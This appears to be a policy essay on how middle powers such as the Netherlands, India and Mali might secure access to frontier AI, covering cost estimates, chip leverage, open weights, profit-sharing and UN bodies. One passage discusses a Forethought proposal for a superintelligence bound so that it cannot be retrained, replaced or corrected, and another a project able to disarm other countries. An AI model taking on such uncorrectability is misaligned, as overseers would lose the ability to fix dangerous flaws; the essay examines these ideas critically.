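In *The Moonshot*, a June 2026 essay, Leicht describes what it would take for a group of democracies to build frontier AI themselves. He expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to be the most likely founders, and would also allow Britain, Japan and South Korea to join. Members would commit most of their money irrevocably, because the United States would try to lure them away one at a time. A company run like a private one would do the research, and each government would deal with it through a senior official.

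| Item | Cost over four years, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to win over voters, regions and industries | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity, power plants and grid | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for programming | 3 |

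These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that he is no expert on chips and claims only the right order of magnitude. The total comes to $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* projects five American technology companies will invest in 2026. Leicht considers such comparisons misleading because those companies also have to serve billions of users.

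Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years. If it began one year behind, it would have to cover three years of American progress in that time. Hiring American researchers would help at first, but may help less as companies divide up their secrets and leave more of the research to AI. Until the project had its own programming agents, it would also need American ones, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival models. Leicht expects the first success in matching the frontier to help for "about three months", after which the project would need customers or more public money to stay level.

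The United States could stop the project by refusing to sell it chips. To prevent this, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials. Nvidia depends on those supplies, so it would have a reason to argue for the project in Washington. But the members would use up their best threat just to keep buying chips.

Leicht expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion if governments take six months to approve the money, and concludes that the project will probably never happen. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

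Leicht also rejects a cheaper project that would stay some months behind the frontier. He argues that if the United States hides its best AI, the project's developers can't see what to copy, and if it sells its best AI, buying is cheaper. This argument overlooks interruptions in access. A domestic model one year behind would compete poorly with the frontier, but it could keep hospitals and ministries running through a 19-day cut-off. Leicht's own earlier essay, *Import Imperatives*, recommends combining several import deals with some domestic capability below the frontier. Brookings similarly advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, Canada has chosen a similar mix of domestic capacity, narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues.

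### Chips for frontier access

A plan that Forethought published in 2026 advises middle powers not to build frontier AI. It argues that the United States needs them to beat China, so they should help but insist on access to frontier AI in return. Under this deal, "chips for frontier access", allies would keep supplying chips and chip-making equipment, and the United States would give their firms the same commercial terms as American firms and their armies comparable access.

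The threat behind the deal is to supply China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments now consider, but sees no other credible alternative to being "supplicants". Many of these countries rely on American troops or nuclear weapons for their defence, which seriously weakens the threat. China would also have to offer better terms and keep to them, and a country that had just broken with Washington would have little power to make it do so.

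An ally might supply the United States with chips for years and then lose access once the United States had superintelligence. Forethought therefore suggests kill switches on American data centres, so that allies could destroy them if the United States broke the deal. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. Either would bind the two sides more tightly than a treaty. But the United States would have to let foreigners threaten its most valuable industry, and a false alarm or a hacker could trigger the data centres' destruction.

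The second stage is in case economic leverage runs out. Middle powers would demand that the superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, and meanwhile press for military AI that obeys international law. The United States could still become vastly richer than them, and would lose only the option of conquest, which it may not want anyway.

The promise would be binding only if the United States could not undo it by retraining the AI, replacing it with a stronger one or bombing the computers it runs on. Forethought concedes that this means permanently handing military and political power to AI, which voters might consider insane. Nobody could correct the AI if it turned out to have a dangerous flaw. Besides examining the AI, inspectors would have to judge whether any combination of people and other AIs could overpower it, which Forethought compares to predicting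 who would win a civil war. The United States would give up less under a two-year promise, but that would protect the allies only if they had new leverage by the time it expired.

### Open weights and adaptation

Once a country has downloaded a model, the supplier can't switch it off, which no contract can guarantee. The model also limits what foreign companies can charge. Suppose a frontier agent does $20 worth of work for a firm, while an open model does $14 worth and costs $4 to run. The firm gains $10 from the open model, so it will pay at most $10 for the frontier agent. If the frontier agent improves until it does $100 worth of work and the open model stays the same, a single seller can charge up to $90, leaving the firm with the same $10 gain as before.

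Open models therefore protect a country best while the frontier premium is small. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* gives reasons to expect that premium to grow. Followers can keep up more easily when a technique is new, governments may restrict the release of the strongest models, and newer models need a lot of computing power to run. A poor country could be unable to afford the chips to run a model even if the weights are free.

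Middle powers could also focus on adapting frontier AI, as Leicht and Ball recommend in their February 2026 paper, published by the Foundation for American Innovation and the Carnegie Endowment. These countries have working bureaucracies and industries to transform, and adapting AI would spare them the expense of a race they were never going to win. Leicht and Ball ask what contracts could guarantee access, how ministries should change, which bottlenecks a country could control, and how to support citizens when income moves from workers to capital and from users of AI to its builders.

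Adaptation costs the least to start and helps in nearly every future, but part of it is politically hard. Leicht argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that labour markets should become more flexible as AI spreads. In his illustration, a country that bans layoffs keeps unemployment at 5% for a year or two, until its firms go under and the rate jumps to 15%. He gives no evidence for those numbers, and his argument may not reassure people who would lose their jobs right away. Adaptation also makes a country more dependent on its supplier. Forethought counts wide use as leverage, because AI companies would hate to lose a large customer. But the customer would usually lose more, as when a country provides 2% of a company's sales and runs half its economy on the company's AI.

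### The Netherlands, India and Mali

A follower's leverage depends on how much the leader would lose without it, and for how long. If the follower is a supplier the leader can't yet replace, the leader would lose at most roughly the yearly output that depends on the supply, multiplied by the number of years a replacement would take. These invented figures show how that limit could change.

| Stage | Leader's output that depends on the supplier | Time needed to replace it | Largest possible loss |
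|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $1 trillion a year | 10 years | $10 trillion |
| Middle | $3 trillion a year | 5 years | $15 trillion |
| Late | $20 trillion a year | 1 month | $1.7 trillion |

The supplier's leverage rises at first, because the leader needs it more every year, but collapses once the leader's AI can quickly design a substitute. Most exports don't bring even that early gain in leverage. If a country sells the leader $10 billion of goods that others also make, those sales matter less as the leader grows. RAND's essay *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* says the gap between middle and great powers may widen rather than shrink. In RAND's model of two competing blocs, followers do better if they act early. The notes to an episode of the podcast High Variance with Leicht put the time left to act in "low single-digit years".

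ASML's chip-printing machines give the Netherlands the strongest single source of leverage of any small country. The Dutch government would still struggle to use it alone, because the machines contain American parts and the country relies on NATO. Withholding the machines would also take effect slowly. If ASML stopped deliveries, every chip already in an American data centre would keep running, while the United States could end Dutch access to its AI within hours. In an intelligence explosion that lasted a few months, the chip shortage might arrive too late to matter. Partners such as Japan and South Korea would bring control of other bottlenecks in chip production and share any retaliation.

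India has no equivalent of ASML, but it has more than 1.4 billion people, many software engineers, nuclear weapons and a long habit of dealing with rival powers without joining either side. AI companies want Indian customers, and Washington would not want to push India towards China. But the average Indian spends little on AI so far, and India's nuclear weapons, though they can deter an invasion, don't give anyone a reason to sell it a model. India's position is strongest while two leaders compete for it, and would weaken if one of them won.

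Mali has far less to offer. Its annual output is roughly $25 billion, and it exports gold and some lithium, which the leader could buy elsewhere. It can bargain over its minerals, as it did in 2025 when it took over a mine run by the Canadian company Barrick and then reached a settlement. That gets Mali a better share of a mine but no influence over AI. It can't host a gigawatt data centre when its own cities lack power, and it would add little money to a coalition. Open models and joint action with other poor countries would help. Beyond that, Mali depends on what richer countries choose to share.

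### Plans for sharing

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one form of sharing in 2020, the Windfall Clause, in which AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits they later make. Suppose a company promises 20% of its profits above 1% of world output (about $1.1 trillion). If it made $5 trillion in profit in a year, it would give away $780 billion, or about $144 for each of the 5.4 billion people in Latham-Proença's estimate of what poor countries lose. That would be welcome in Mali, but it is small compared with the income lost to a ten-year lag.

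People could also share the gains from AGI by owning shares in the companies that build it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that corporations build AGI under a framework set by their government, with shareholders from all over the world, stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. International agreements could be added where feasible. *Open Global Investment*, a post that compares the model with its rivals, says foreign governments could buy shares too. It also reports Bostrom's argument that the plan is robust because it relies on property rights, which people have tested for far longer than any new institution for AI. Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo and offers it for comparison rather than out of strong conviction.

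Mali's entire annual output would buy only half a percent of a company worth $5 trillion, so somebody would have to give the poorest countries shares or lend them the money. A small shareholder also has little say in what the company builds or whom it serves, so owning shares could make a country richer without making it more independent.

In a joint project, governments would own the AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project that would have a monopoly on building AGI and make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The proposal borrows heavily from Intelsat, the consortium that countries formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61% of Intelsat, and its partners got the service and a minority of the votes. An American government might accept similar terms for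 AGI because it would keep most of the control, but that would leave India or Mali with only a limited voice.

### What the UN can do

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments together with companies, academics and civil society. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July and was due to last two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

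The panel's work is valuable to a country with few AI researchers. Officials in Bamako can read the same assessment as officials in Washington, without relying on a company that wants to sell them something. The panel admits that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Its authority depends on staying independent of governments while keeping their support, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, whose author represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI.

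Neither body can order a company to share a model, inspect a data centre or stop the US government from cutting off customers. Their mandate excludes military AI, and the panel may inform governments but not tell them what to do. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. A second Dialogue is in preparation, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the Dialogue's new co-chairs to build it around the panel's findings. Lagging countries could use the Dialogue to agree on common demands, but they would then have to pursue them elsewhere.

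### Would the leader keep its promise?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a speculative, extreme case in which the first project to build superintelligence could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project might give some of that power back, but nobody could force it to. A promise to share would then last only if people or institutions inside the leading country upheld it.

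Property law might protect foreign owners, since American courts and shareholders would have their own interest in protecting ownership. But a government can treat foreign owners differently from domestic ones. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves without abolishing property rights at home. Assets held abroad are therefore safe only while the host government wants them to be, although Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Western governments might not do the same to a friendly country.

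A leading country's generosity might last longer because giving would cost it relatively little. If its economy were 50 times the size of a follower's, it could double the follower's income by giving away 2% of its own. But most rich countries have never met the target the UN set them in 1970 of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

Lagging countries would depend less on the leader's promises if it shared things it could not easily take back. Robots, power stations, trained engineers and model weights on a country's own computers would keep working after a change of government in Washington. Lagging countries can ask for them now, while American companies want customers and the American government wants allies against China. A licence that Washington could cancel, or dividends that an American bank had to release, would leave them relying on the leader's goodwill every year.
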